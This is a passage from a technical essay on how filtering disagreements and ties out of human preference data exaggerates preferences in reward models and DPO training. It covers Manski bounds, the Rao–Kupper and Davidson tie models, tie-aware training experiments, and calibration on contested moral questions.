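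This is the clearest support so far for premise 3, that a model fitted to the remaining comparisons predicts firmer preferences than people have. But the factor of n holds only if annotators vote independently. Suppose that on 30% of panels something makes all three annotators vote alike, with a 60% chance of A. Then about half of the 60/40 pairs are kept, and only 67% of their labels favor A. Correlated votes weaken the exaggeration because a unanimous vote is less informative when the annotators would have agreed anyway.

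*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions may shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction. If so, the annotators would agree with one another, and filtering the data for agreement would keep their shared bias. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no measurements.

Filters that compare a label with a reward model's choice, as Skywork's main filter did, work much worse on even splits. For any given pair, they can keep only the label that the reward model already favors. If people are split 50/50 and the reward model slightly favors A, the filter removes every label for B, and the remaining labels unanimously favor A even though people have no collective preference.

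### Bounds without assumptions about the missing votes

The economist Charles Manski took a different approach to missing answers. Instead of modeling them, he asked what the remaining data can prove on their own. By the law of total probability,

P(A) = P(A | kept) × P(kept) + P(A | dropped) × P(dropped)

The dataset gives every term here except P(A | dropped), which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the lowest and highest possible values of P(A). If a developer drops 35% of the votes and 80% of the rest favor A, true support for A is at least 0.80 × 0.65, or 52%, and at most 52% + 35%, or 87%.

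The width of this interval always equals the share of votes that are missing. Collecting more data under the same rule doesn't narrow it. Horowitz and Manski (1995) state more generally that, except in special cases, non-response makes it impossible to determine a population figure exactly without untestable assumptions, but researchers can still find bounds for it.

The bounds can be very wide. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies them to a national New York Times/Siena College poll taken before the 2024 presidential election. Callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 responded. Among those who named one of the two candidates, Donald Trump had 54.4%, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

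Dominitz and Manski also show how partial knowledge about the non-respondents narrows the range. If Trump's support among them was between 30% and 70%, the margin shrinks to 19.7 points.

The same approach works well for an agreement filter, because the rule limits how the dropped votes can have split. With three annotators and a unanimity rule, every dropped pair split 2–1, so support for A among the dropped votes is between one third and two thirds. With five annotators and a four-vote rule, every dropped pair split 3–2, so that support is between 40% and 60%.

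| What is known about the dropped 35% of votes | True support for A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52–87% |
| Three annotators, unanimity required | 64–75% |
| Five annotators, four matching votes required | 66–73% |

All three ranges have the same midpoint, 69.5%, but only the first contains the 80% found in the filtered data. Someone who downloads a filtered dataset can therefore correct much of the bias in an overall share if the developer has published the filtering rule and the share of pairs it removed. The bounds don't describe individual pairs, though, so they can't restore the missing examples for training.

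No such rule is available for skipped pairs and ties. In the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues, the more popular patient got 89% of the votes when the coin flips were dropped. Counting every flip as a vote against that patient lowers the share to about 62%, and counting every flip as a vote for that patient raises it to about 92%. A second group, which had to choose, gave the same patient 83%. If the two groups were alike, about 70% of the coin flips hid a leaning toward that patient. Dropping the flips assumes 89%, and counting them as half votes assumes 50%.

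Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong suggest narrowing the bounds with a language model. They study customer ratings, which people may give or withhold depending on how satisfied they were. Even when a rating is missing, the company usually has the conversation, and a language model can use it to estimate how satisfied the customer was. The estimate can be inaccurate, as long as it is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating, once her true satisfaction and the recorded facts about her are taken into account. In experiments based on real customer-service dialogues, the method made the intervals about 89% narrower.

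A developer could apply the same method to skipped pairs, using a language model's guess about each missing vote, but the method's assumption seems less likely to hold there. If a sensitive topic makes annotators skip a pair and also makes the language model favor the cautious answer, the guesses and the skipping are connected in a way the method requires them not to be.

### Where the comparison with surveys fails

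A developer who filters out votes after collecting them still has them and can put them back, as Zhang and colleagues did with HelpSteer2's high-disagreement samples. The developer therefore has no missing data and doesn't need Heckman's model or Manski's bounds. Only outsiders who receive the filtered dataset are in a position like that of a pollster, who can't recover an answer that a person refused to give.

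Other losses can't be recovered from the existing data. When Meta's Llama 2 annotators had to pick a side, nobody recorded who would have called the pair a tie. A Skywork annotator who discarded a pair because she couldn't tell which answer was better cast no vote. A developer who collects one vote per pair can't tell where a second annotator would have disagreed. These cases are much closer to a refusal in a survey, and developers can fill the gap only by collecting new judgments.

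The analogy with missing data also assumes that people who call a tie have a preference they didn't report. Suppose 100 people judge a pair, and 40 choose A, 20 choose B and 40 call it a tie. If those last 40 do have a preference, as Berinsky believed of his abstainers, then true support for A is between 40% and 80%. But if they find the answers equally good, or can't rank them, there is no missing preference to estimate, and the result is 40 for A, 20 for B and 40 ties.

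Dropping the ties then gives A 67%, which correctly measures A's support among people with a preference. Pollsters do the same when they report the two-candidate share without undecided voters. This suits an election, where only votes for a candidate decide the result, but is less suitable for describing what people think about assisted dying, so developers need to justify treating ties as missing.

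A survey respondent's opinion is missing because she didn't answer, whereas an agreement filter can drop an annotator's firm, carefully considered judgment because someone else disagreed with it. The bias formula applies in both cases, but the filter doesn't selectively remove weak or embarrassing opinions, as nonresponse to Berinsky's question did.

The most serious objection is that preference data serves a different purpose from survey data. A survey estimates what share of a population holds a view, while labels, as Eckman and colleagues note, teach a model patterns so that it can predict labels for new cases. If a developer only needs to know which answer is better, a unanimity rule with independent annotators doesn't harm the ranking. Multiplying every score gap by three leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it doesn't affect results on a benchmark that counts correct choices.

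But language-model training uses the size of the gaps as well as the order. In DPO with a β of 0.1, a model that fits the true 60/40 split multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by about 58. If it fits the filtered labels instead, the factor is 58 cubed, or roughly 190,000. The developer could cancel this exactly by raising β to 0.3. Developers who choose β by judging the finished model's answers may make part of that correction without knowing that the filter made it necessary. However, a single β can't fix a dataset in which some pairs had three annotators and others five.

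## Statistical models that include ties

An agreement filter exaggerates preferences because it deletes pairs on which people disagreed. Dropping ties deletes the votes of people who chose neither answer, and the effect on the scores depends on why people call ties. In the 1960s, statisticians began extending the Bradley–Terry formula to include ties as a third outcome. AI researchers have mainly adopted two of these extensions, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). Dropping ties still gives correct score gaps if Davidson's model is right, but makes the gaps too wide if Rao and Kupper's is right.

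### A threshold for naming a winner

Write d for the score gap, r_A − r_B. The Bradley–Terry formula describes an annotator who perceives this gap with some random error and picks A whenever the perceived gap is above zero. If the error follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, she picks A with probability

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Rao and Kupper kept the random error and changed the rule for choosing. As Chen and colleagues recount, they reasoned that some judges can't detect small differences, so a judge names a winner only when the perceived gap exceeds a threshold α. This is Luce's threshold for sweetened coffee with random error added. The annotator votes for A if the perceived gap is above α, votes for B if it is below −α, and calls anything in between a tie:

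P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Most papers write the threshold as a tie parameter, ν = exp(α), and turn each score r into a strength, λ = exp(r). The same formulas then read

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + ν × λ_B)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

When ν is 1, the threshold is zero, so ties never occur and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equally good answers tie with probability (ν − 1) / (ν + 1). If ν is 3, half of the votes on such a pair are ties and each answer wins a quarter.

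### Davidson's ratio rule

Davidson began with a principle about choice in general. Luce's choice axiom holds that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. If people choose A over B by 3 to 2 when they have only those two buttons, they should still choose A over B by 3 to 2 after the developer adds a tie button, however many of them press it:

P(A wins) / P(B wins) = λ_A / λ_B

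Rao and Kupper's model does not follow this rule. With a gap of 1, Bradley–Terry gives odds of 2.7 to 1 for A, while Rao–Kupper with ν = 3 gives odds of 4.4 to 1 among the votes that are not ties.

The axiom leaves open how many ties there are. Davidson settled this by tying their frequency to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product:

P(tie) = 2ν × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins))

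Since the three probabilities must add up to 1, it follows that

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A × λ_B))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_A × λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A × λ_B))

Here a ν of 0 rules out ties, and equally good answers tie with probability ν / (1 + ν), so half of the votes between them are ties when ν is 1. The two models' tie parameters are therefore on different scales. The scale of Davidson's parameter also varies between papers. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the factor of 2, which doubles ν for the same data.

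Set to agree on equal answers, the models diverge as the gap grows.

| True gap | Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 (A wins / B wins / tie) | Davidson, ν = 1 (A wins / B wins / tie) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 25% / 50% | 25% / 25% / 50% |
| 1 | 47.5% / 10.9% / 41.5% | 38.7% / 14.3% / 47.0% |
| 3 | 87.0% / 1.6% / 11.4% | 66.8% / 3.3% / 29.8% |

### What dropping ties does to the gap

Under Davidson's model, the calculation takes one line. Removing the ties leaves wins and losses in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, so A's share of the remaining votes is

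λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B) = σ(d)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model that fits the remaining votes perfectly learns the correct gap for every pair.

The developer still loses the tie rate, since the remaining data look the same whether 5% or 60% of people called a tie. The estimates also become less precise. Precision is measured with Fisher information, which adds up across votes, so 10% more information is equivalent to 10% more votes. If ν is known and equals 1, keeping the ties adds no information when two answers are equally good, because a tie doesn't favor either answer. It adds about 13% when the gap is 1 and more than doubles the information when the gap is 3, because every tie is then evidence that the better answer isn't further ahead.

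Under Rao–Kupper, the odds among the remaining votes are P(A wins) / P(B wins). Substituting the formulas and taking logarithms gives

fitted gap = d + log((1 + ν × exp(d)) / (ν + exp(d)))

When the true gap d is positive, the extra term is also positive, so the fitted gap is larger than the true one. Near d = 0, the fitted gap is about 2ν / (ν + 1) times the true gap. When ν is 3, that ratio is 1.5, and a true gap of 1 is fitted as 1.47.

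Differentiating the formula shows that the fitted gap grows 1 + t times as fast as the true gap, where t is the tie rate at that point. If 20% of votes on close pairs are ties, dropping them inflates small gaps by 20%. The tie rate can't reach 100%, so the fitted gap is always less than twice the true one.

Suppose the assisted-dying pair has a true gap of 0.405, which gives a 60/40 split when everyone picks a side. With a tie button and a ν of 3, Rao–Kupper predicts 33.3% for A, 18.2% for B and 48.5% ties. Dropping the ties leaves A with 65% of the votes and raises the fitted gap to 0.61. In DPO with a β of 0.1, a perfect fit would multiply the odds of writing A by about 430 instead of 58. This distortion is much smaller than the one from the unanimity rule for three annotators, which raised the same factor to about 190,000.

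The contrast between the models partly reflects how each defines the true gap. Davidson's gap is the log odds among people who name a winner, so dropping everyone else leaves it unchanged. Rao and Kupper's gap also covers people who perceive a slight difference but don't act on it. To know which gap describes people's preferences, a developer has to find out how those who call a tie would choose if they had to.

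### When annotators have to choose

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that such people toss a coin. They take Rao–Kupper as the true model and imagine that a developer offers no tie button. Everyone who would have called a tie then picks A or B at random, and the developer fits Bradley–Terry to the result. The fitted gap is

fitted gap = d + log((2ν + (1 + ν²) × exp(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν × exp(−d)))

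For a positive gap, the added term is now negative, so with a ν of 3, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.77. Liu and colleagues therefore find a bias in the opposite direction from the one that dropping ties produces under the same model. The directions differ because coin tosses add evenly split votes to the data, whereas dropping ties removes votes from people who were mostly close to indifferent.

The next table applies each treatment to a true gap of 1.

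| What happens to the people who would call a tie | Fitted gap, Rao–Kupper (ν = 3) | Fitted gap, Davidson (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer drops their votes | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| They toss a coin, or count as half a win for each answer | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| They follow whatever slight difference they perceive | 1.00 | No prediction |

The last row shows an alternative that Liu and colleagues don't consider. If annotators who are forced to choose still act on a faint impression of the gap, their votes follow Bradley–Terry exactly and there is no bias to correct.

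The kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues allows a rough check of the Rao–Kupper model, because one group had to choose a patient and another could flip a coin. The check treats the survey's 15 questions as a single pair. The more popular patient received 83% of the forced votes, which implies a gap of 1.59. People who could flip a coin did so about 30% of the time, which implies a ν of about 2.8. From these two numbers, the model predicts that the popular patient's share would be 90% with the flips dropped and 78% with each flip counted as half a vote. The observed shares were 89% and 77%. If people in the forced group had broken their ties at random, they would have given that patient about 77% of their votes, not 83%.

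This partly supports the threshold explanation and the view that dropping moral ties moderately exaggerates a majority. But pooling 15 questions hides how poorly a single threshold fits some of them. On one question, 90% of the forced group chose the same patient. With a ν of 2.8, only about 20% of the other group should have flipped a coin, but 35 of 62 people (56%) did. Many of them must have had a reason for flipping other than the closeness of the two patients.

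Liu and colleagues argue that the bias they describe matters in practice because many pairs are close. They cite an analysis of Anthropic's public preference data in which ten reward models scored every pair, and the average gap lay between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the pairs. Few people would care which answer they got in one pair with a gap near zero. The user asks for help with a running routine, and one answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, while the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for.

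For existing datasets, they propose subtracting the expected bias during training. They also had open-weight language models label ties in a public dataset, and a model fine-tuned with Rao–Kupper on those labels beat one fine-tuned with Bradley–Terry. They name the lack of ties from human annotators as the study's main limitation.

### Two camps look like sharp eyesight

Both tie-aware models treat a tie as a sign that two answers are close in value. They assume that annotators share the same underlying gap in value between the answers and differ only by random error, so they don't fit a population that is divided over which answer is better.

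Suppose half of the annotators strongly favor answer A on assisted dying, with a gap of +3, and the other half favor B, with a gap of −3. Under Rao–Kupper with a ν of 3, about 11% of their votes are ties and the rest split evenly. If all the annotators instead found the answers equally good, half of their votes would be ties. Davidson's model gives 30% ties in the first case and 50% in the second. Once a developer drops the ties, both datasets show the same even split between A and B.

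Keeping the ties preserves the difference in the data, but a tie-aware model with a single ν can't represent it. The scores of A and B must be equal to match the even split, and equal scores imply 50% ties. If the developer lets ν vary from pair to pair, a value of 1.26 fits the divided population perfectly. However, the model then interprets the data as two equally good answers judged by annotators with unusually sharp perception, which is badly wrong. A developer who looks at the raw counts can still use an even split with few ties as a warning sign of polarization.

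Something like this happens with real votes. Ameli and colleagues fitted both models to Chatbot Arena, which compares whole chatbots rather than individual answers. With one tie parameter for all pairs of chatbots, the models' errors on ties exceeded 10%. The researchers then gave each pair its own parameter, built from contributions by the two chatbots to keep the number of parameters manageable, and this reduced the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude. So the score gap alone is a poor guide to how often people call a tie. The study doesn't establish what the extra parameters represent. They could reflect polarization, differences in the questions that each pair of chatbots received, or something else.

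Incomparability causes a different failure. Suppose people find answers A and B equally hard to rank, so half of the votes are ties and the rest split evenly. Suppose also that A+, the version of A with a charity's phone number added, wins 75% of votes against A, loses 4% and ties 21%. Rao–Kupper with a ν of 3 fits both results, with a gap of 0 between A and B and a gap of 2.2 between A+ and A. Because A and B have equal scores, the model must predict the same percentages for A+ against B as for A+ against A. But an annotator who finds the moral positions incomparable would still call A+ and B a tie. Any model that gives each answer one score and predicts ties from the difference, including Davidson's, has the same defect.

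### Tie-aware training in DPO

Chen and colleagues were the first to test tie-aware models in DPO. They replaced the Bradley–Terry probability in the loss with the probability of whatever the label recorded, a win or a tie. With d as the gap in DPO scores, the Rao–Kupper version has the following losses:

- Clear pair: −log σ(d − α)
- Tied pair: −log[(ν² − 1) × σ(d − α) × σ(−d − α)]

The Davidson version has these:

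- Clear pair: log(1 + exp(−d) + 2ν × exp(−d/2))
- Tied pair: log(1 + exp(−d) + 2ν × exp(−d/2)) − log(2ν × exp(−d/2))

The researchers set ν to 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson, on the assumption that equally good answers tie half of the time.

On clear pairs, all three versions of DPO widen the gap in favor of the winner, but they treat ties differently. Ordinary DPO pushes the gap toward whichever answer is labeled the winner, and pushes hardest when the model ranks the two answers the other way round. The tie-aware versions push the gap back toward zero, and don't push when it is already zero. With these settings, the strength of that push at a gap of 1 is 0.37 under Rao–Kupper and 0.12 under Davidson, on a scale where ordinary DPO's push on a clear pair can't exceed 1. As the gap grows, these strengths approach 1 and 0.5, respectively.

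For translation, Chen and colleagues trained BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model with about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 16,000 clear and 16,000 tied Chinese–English pairs, and on a much smaller French–English set with about 800 of each. They used BLEURT, an automatic quality score, to sort the pairs into clear and tied. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained Pythia-2.8B. That dataset didn't obviously mark ties, so they ran ordinary DPO on all of it, then labeled the pair with the smallest gap for each post as tied. This produced about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data.

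Adding ties to the training data harmed ordinary DPO but not the tie-aware versions. With ties included, those versions roughly matched the best results of ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone. They also stayed closer to the frozen reference copy as measured by KL divergence, which captures how much two models' output probabilities differ. This is usually an advantage, because a model that moves far from the reference copy can lose abilities that the preference data don't cover.

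A further test bears directly on premise 3, that a model fitted to the remaining comparisons predicts firmer preferences than people have. The researchers looked at the gaps that each trained model assigned to ties among new Chinese–English pairs. These are the results at a β of 0.1, where "ties correctly identified" means that the Rao–Kupper formula, applied to the model's gap, gave a tie more probability than a win.

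| Training | Gap on tied pairs (mean ± standard deviation) | Ties correctly identified | Clear pairs correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 33.1% | 87.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 71.7% | 74.5% |

A gap of 13 corresponds to a preference probability of over 99.999%. The model trained only on clear pairs gave one translation a near-certain preference in nearly every tied pair, although the two were close to identical in quality. Training on ties removed most of that certainty, even in ordinary DPO, where each tie was assigned an arbitrary winner. However, the models trained on ties also misclassified more clear pairs as ties.

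This result shows that dropping ties can make a model overconfident, but the experiment's conditions favored that outcome. Each clear pair consisted of the best and worst of 32 translations, and the label always agreed with BLEURT, so nothing in the training data taught the model to learn a moderate gap between two translations. Human labels on clear pairs contain some disagreement, which would limit the gaps a model learns. The ties in this experiment were also translations with near-equal scores on a metric, which have little in common with a person's doubts about whether to help her father die.

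In the final version of their paper, from 2025, Chen and colleagues report that their tie-aware versions also outperformed ordinary DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. According to their conference slides, the ties in the new translation test were pairs that quality metrics had ranked differently. For mathematics, they sampled eight solutions to each problem and, if all eight were correct, used two at random as a tie. The translation test is a little closer to the moral case, because its ties reflect a conflict between standards and not just a small difference on one of them. The tie-aware models gained on every metric in this test. It would be interesting to repeat it with human judges who disagree.

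### Ties from human voters

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) use ties from human voters in *TODO*. Their method is a version of DPO that uses the Rao–Kupper formula with a threshold α of 0.5. They trained Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, on votes from Chatbot Arena, once without ties and once with ties making up 17% of the data. They then measured how often each model predicted the human choice on new pairs, and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers on MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions scored out of 10.

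| Method and training data | Accuracy on new pairs | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, no ties | 77.47% | 5.50 |
| Ordinary DPO, 17% ties | 76.33% | 5.71 |
| TODO, no ties | 76.80% | 5.52 |
| TODO, 17% ties | 78.47% | 5.83 |

Ties lowered accuracy for ordinary DPO and raised it for the tie-aware version, as Chen and colleagues found with automatic ties, but the differences are small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,500 pairs, the size Guo and colleagues used in their main experiments, which would give each figure a margin of error of about 2 points. On MT Bench, ordinary DPO improved with ties as well, so the tie-aware formula can't fully explain the improvement.

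Other results from Guo and colleagues also make it hard to credit the ties for TODO's advantage. In larger experiments, they used answers that GPT-4 had scored and treated equal scores as ties. One such pair contained two correct answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois that differed only in wording and format. The researchers kept the dataset at 20,000 pairs and varied the share of ties from 0 to 30%. For Mistral, TODO's score on MT Bench fell steadily from 6.74 with no ties to 6.24 with 30%, but stayed above ordinary DPO's at every step. A Llama 3 model did best with 20% ties. So for Mistral, at least, the advantage came from the changed formula for clear pairs and was largest when there were no ties.

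Using that changed formula after dropping the ties makes the model more confident about contested pairs than ordinary DPO would. The loss for a clear pair, −log σ(d − α), assumes that close comparisons went into a separate tie category. If a developer has discarded that category, minimizing the loss on a 60/40 split gives a gap of 0.53 with Guo and colleagues' threshold, compared with 0.405 under ordinary DPO. The tie-aware loss may still help on benchmarks that only count correct choices.

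Evidence from world models, which predict how an environment changes after an action, suggests that the treatment of ties sometimes barely matters. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) used preferences to train world models in small puzzle games. A simulated judge preferred whichever of two predictions was closer to the truth and called a tie when their errors were identical. *RENEW* compared leaving ties out with including them in the Bradley–Terry loss with a label of 0.5. With 10,000 labels, the effect was small and inconsistent. On the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties lowered the basic method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised an improved method's error from 0.078 to 0.085, and the confidence intervals overlapped in both cases.

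Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured how accurate the predictions were, not how firm the implied preferences were, so this result is little evidence about confidence. Their judge was also never undecided between dissimilar things. None of these training experiments used ties on moral questions. The kidney survey did record such ties, but it didn't involve training a language model.

### Ties that developers make on purpose

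Some researchers now add ties to the data deliberately, to teach a model what should not affect its choices. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) observe that preference training makes models rely on irrelevant features such as length, formatting and agreement with the user. They trace this to two properties of the data. Winning answers may be longer on average, so the model learns to favor length directly. Length may also be correlated with quality, so the model attributes some of the effect of quality to length. Collecting more data of the same kind solves neither problem, because both are properties of the distribution the data comes from.

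Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in irrelevant features. The mathematics is easiest with one relevant feature and one irrelevant feature that are uncorrelated. As long as score gaps stay small, the weight that DPO gives to length is proportional to

(average difference in length between winner and loser) / (average squared difference in length)

The developer picks the winner of each tie at random, so the length differences in ties cancel out in the numerator, but their squares still add to the denominator. If there are as many ties as clear pairs, with length differences of similar size, including the ties halves the weight on length. The two members of a tie are equal in quality, so ties add nothing to the numerator or denominator for quality, and the weight on quality doesn't change.

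*Selective Tie Learning*, an October 2026 follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues, examined which ties help most. The strength of the correction from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the tie's DPO score gap. This function is zero when m is zero and levels off at 1 as m grows, so a tie produces no correction if the model already scores the two responses equally. The most useful ties tend to be those on which the model is wrongly confident, and the paper's simpler selection rule picks the ties with the largest gaps.

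They tested this rule on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, with two tasks. In the first, the model recommends a hotel. Price, distance and star rating matter, while seven other details, such as the building's age, are irrelevant but correlate with quality in the training data. A tie pairs a hotel profile with a copy in which those seven details are replaced. In the second task, the safer of two answers is always better but also usually contains more emojis. A tie pairs a safe answer with the same answer without its emojis. For the final test, they reversed the misleading correlations.

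| Ties added | Hotel accuracy | Emoji accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |

These gains came from ordinary DPO with a random winner for each tie, without Rao–Kupper or Davidson. They complicate the earlier finding that many arena draws are harmless to drop because they come from easy questions with definite answers. Two answers that both name Paris as the capital of France, one in a sentence and one under a heading with bullet points, closely resemble the ties that Moya and colleagues construct. A developer who deletes such ties loses no evidence of moral disagreement, but may lose evidence that bullet points are irrelevant. Nobody has yet measured how much natural ties of this kind help.

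The method depends on the judgment of whoever decides that two answers are equally good. A commenter on *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a LessWrong forum post about the first of the two papers, pointed out that developers can only select ties by their best available judgment of quality, which may be flawed. A respondent conceded that tie training can't take a model beyond that judgment, but said it can still reduce reliance on cruder signs of quality.

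The assisted dying example raises a further difficulty because answers A and B differ in things that matter a great deal, the father's right to choose and his protection from a rushed decision, whereas the members of a constructed tie differ only in things that don't matter. Training on that pair as a tie pushes the model to give the two considerations weights that exactly offset each other, so that a slightly stronger case for either would decide the comparison. An annotator who called the tie because she could not weigh one consideration against the other has not endorsed those weights.

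## Calibration on moral questions and how current models score

Premise 3 is that a model trained on the remaining comparisons gives its favored answer a higher probability than people's votes justify. To test this, researchers need a standard for when a probability is right. The usual standard, calibration, assumes that every question has a correct answer.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. For a model that chooses among answers, researchers collect the items on which its favored answer had a probability of about 90%, and check whether that answer was correct on 90% of them. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the items into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

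ECE = sum over bins of (share of items in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

When annotators disagree, researchers usually count the majority's choice as correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that this penalizes accurate predictions. A model that predicts every vote share perfectly would give answer A a 60% chance on the assisted-dying pair. Its preferred answer always matches the majority's, so it would count as correct on every pair. On pairs that split 60/40, its ECE would therefore be 0.40, which makes it look badly underconfident. A model that gave the majority's choice 100% on every pair would have an ECE of zero.

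The researchers demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item has 100 votes, and all the items had divided an earlier panel of five. A perfect predictor, built from the votes, had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained on the task. A standard correction then cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, an almost perfect score, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

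Baan and colleagues propose measuring that distance instead. They call a model calibrated on an item if the probability it gives each answer equals the share of people who would choose that answer. With two answers, the error is the difference between the predicted and actual shares, so a model that gives A 77% when 60% of people choose A is off by 17 points. For preference pairs, this is vote-share calibration. Measuring it on a single pair takes many more votes than the three to five in a typical preference dataset.

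### Vote shares, beliefs and voiced doubt

A model could be called "calibrated" on a moral question if it predicts the vote share, has a reasonable degree of belief in a moral claim, or expresses a suitable amount of doubt in its answers.

In the early 1960s, most white Americans supported laws against marriage between black and white people. A model predicting their votes should have predicted majority support for those laws. But a reasonable degree of belief that the laws were just would have been close to zero, and the right answer to a couple who asked whether their marriage was wrong would have been a plain no.

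Forced votes can also understate doubt. In the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues, one patient received 90% of the votes when people had to choose, but most people opted for a coin flip when they could. A model that predicts 90% is well calibrated to the forced votes, but if it recommends that patient without hesitation, it fails to reflect the reluctance most people felt.

The doubt expressed in an answer can also differ from the model's underlying probabilities. A model might open every reply on assisted dying with "this is a deeply personal decision" and still recommend A 98 times out of 100. A user may also ask for a one-word answer, which leaves no room to express doubt even when the model's probabilities are close to even.

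Some people will object that a model shouldn't give a cruel view a weight of 40% just because 40% of a population holds it. The usual reply is that predicting how people divide on a question differs from endorsing that division. A historian can accurately report how people voted on segregation without supporting it.

That reply works well for a model that someone asks about public opinion. It works less well for a reward model, because developers train another model to earn its scores, so predictions about votes shape that model's behavior. But developers who want to overrule a popular view still need to know that it exists and which questions it affects. If a filter has removed the contested pairs, they can't tell a cruel minority view from a thoughtful one, since neither is in the data.

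The vote share is the easiest of the three targets to measure, because researchers can collect votes. They have no similar set of correct answers to compare against for degrees of belief in moral claims, so most published measurements compare models with votes. These measurements need careful interpretation when the concern is belief or doubt.

### How a filtered test set rewards overconfidence

Even a researcher who measures vote-share calibration can get the wrong result if the test data was filtered the same way as the training data. On pairs where people truly split 60/40 in favor of A, one model might give A a probability of 0.60 and another 0.77. A reward model learns the second figure from such pairs when the developer keeps only those on which all three annotators agree.

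Log loss is the −log penalty used in training, so lower is better. Against individual votes, the expected loss of the accurate model is

−0.6 × log(0.60) − 0.4 × log(0.40) = 0.673

For the overconfident model it is 0.746, so the accurate model correctly ranks higher. If the test set contains only unanimous pairs, A wins 77% of the labels, and the overconfident model ranks higher.

| Labels in the test set | Share of labels for A | Loss of the model that gives 0.60 | Loss of the model that gives 0.77 |
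|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes | 60% | **0.673** | 0.746 |
| Majority of three annotators | 65% | **0.654** | 0.688 |
| Majority of seven annotators | 71% | 0.628 | **0.612** |
| Only pairs on which three annotators agree | 77% | 0.604 | **0.538** |

The accurate model still scores better against majority labels from a small panel, but not against those from seven annotators. Hiring more people per item is normally a sign of quality, but it makes the test worse if the developer records only the majority label.

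Benchmarks that only count correct choices give the two models the same score, because both favor A. A developer who tests a filtered model on filtered or majority-labeled data could therefore see no drop in score, or even an improvement, while the model's probabilities move further from people's votes.

### How moral benchmarks treated contested cases

The best-known moral benchmark, ETHICS, was made to test basic values that people share. It has more than 130,000 scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, utility and everyday morality. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that the benchmark's makers had several people relabel items, required a level of agreement such as four out of five, and discarded ambiguous items.

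Removing ambiguous cases was sensible for the purpose, but it affects how to read a result in the original paper, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Ten English-speaking annotators from India relabeled each short example in the everyday-morality test set, and their majority matched the American label 93.9% of the time. This is good evidence that people in both countries agree on the cases that remained, but poor evidence of how far they agree on morality in general.

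Recent models do well on such items. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority 88–89% of the time on a set derived from ETHICS. The annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.755, roughly twice the 0.32–0.36 that Shafiei and colleagues found when they asked what someone should do in an everyday dilemma. The models gave different moral reasons for their verdicts than people did. Agreement with the majority on items like these doesn't measure how a model handles questions that divide people.

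The 2023 benchmark MoralChoice kept its hard cases and grouped them separately. According to Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, it has 687 scenarios with a clearly preferable action and 680 "high-ambiguity" ones in which each option has a moral drawback. One is about whether to respect or refuse a family member's wish for assisted suicide. But the annotators labeled which moral rules each action breaks, not which action they would choose, so the labels don't give a vote share to compare models against.

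RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark for reward models, has a section called Ties that covers factual questions with several correct answers. A typical prompt asks for a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, without large gaps between the scores of the correct colors. This is a useful check against arbitrary preferences and would detect some of the harm from dropping easy ties, but it doesn't cover answers that differ in ways that matter.

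### From undecided to decisive

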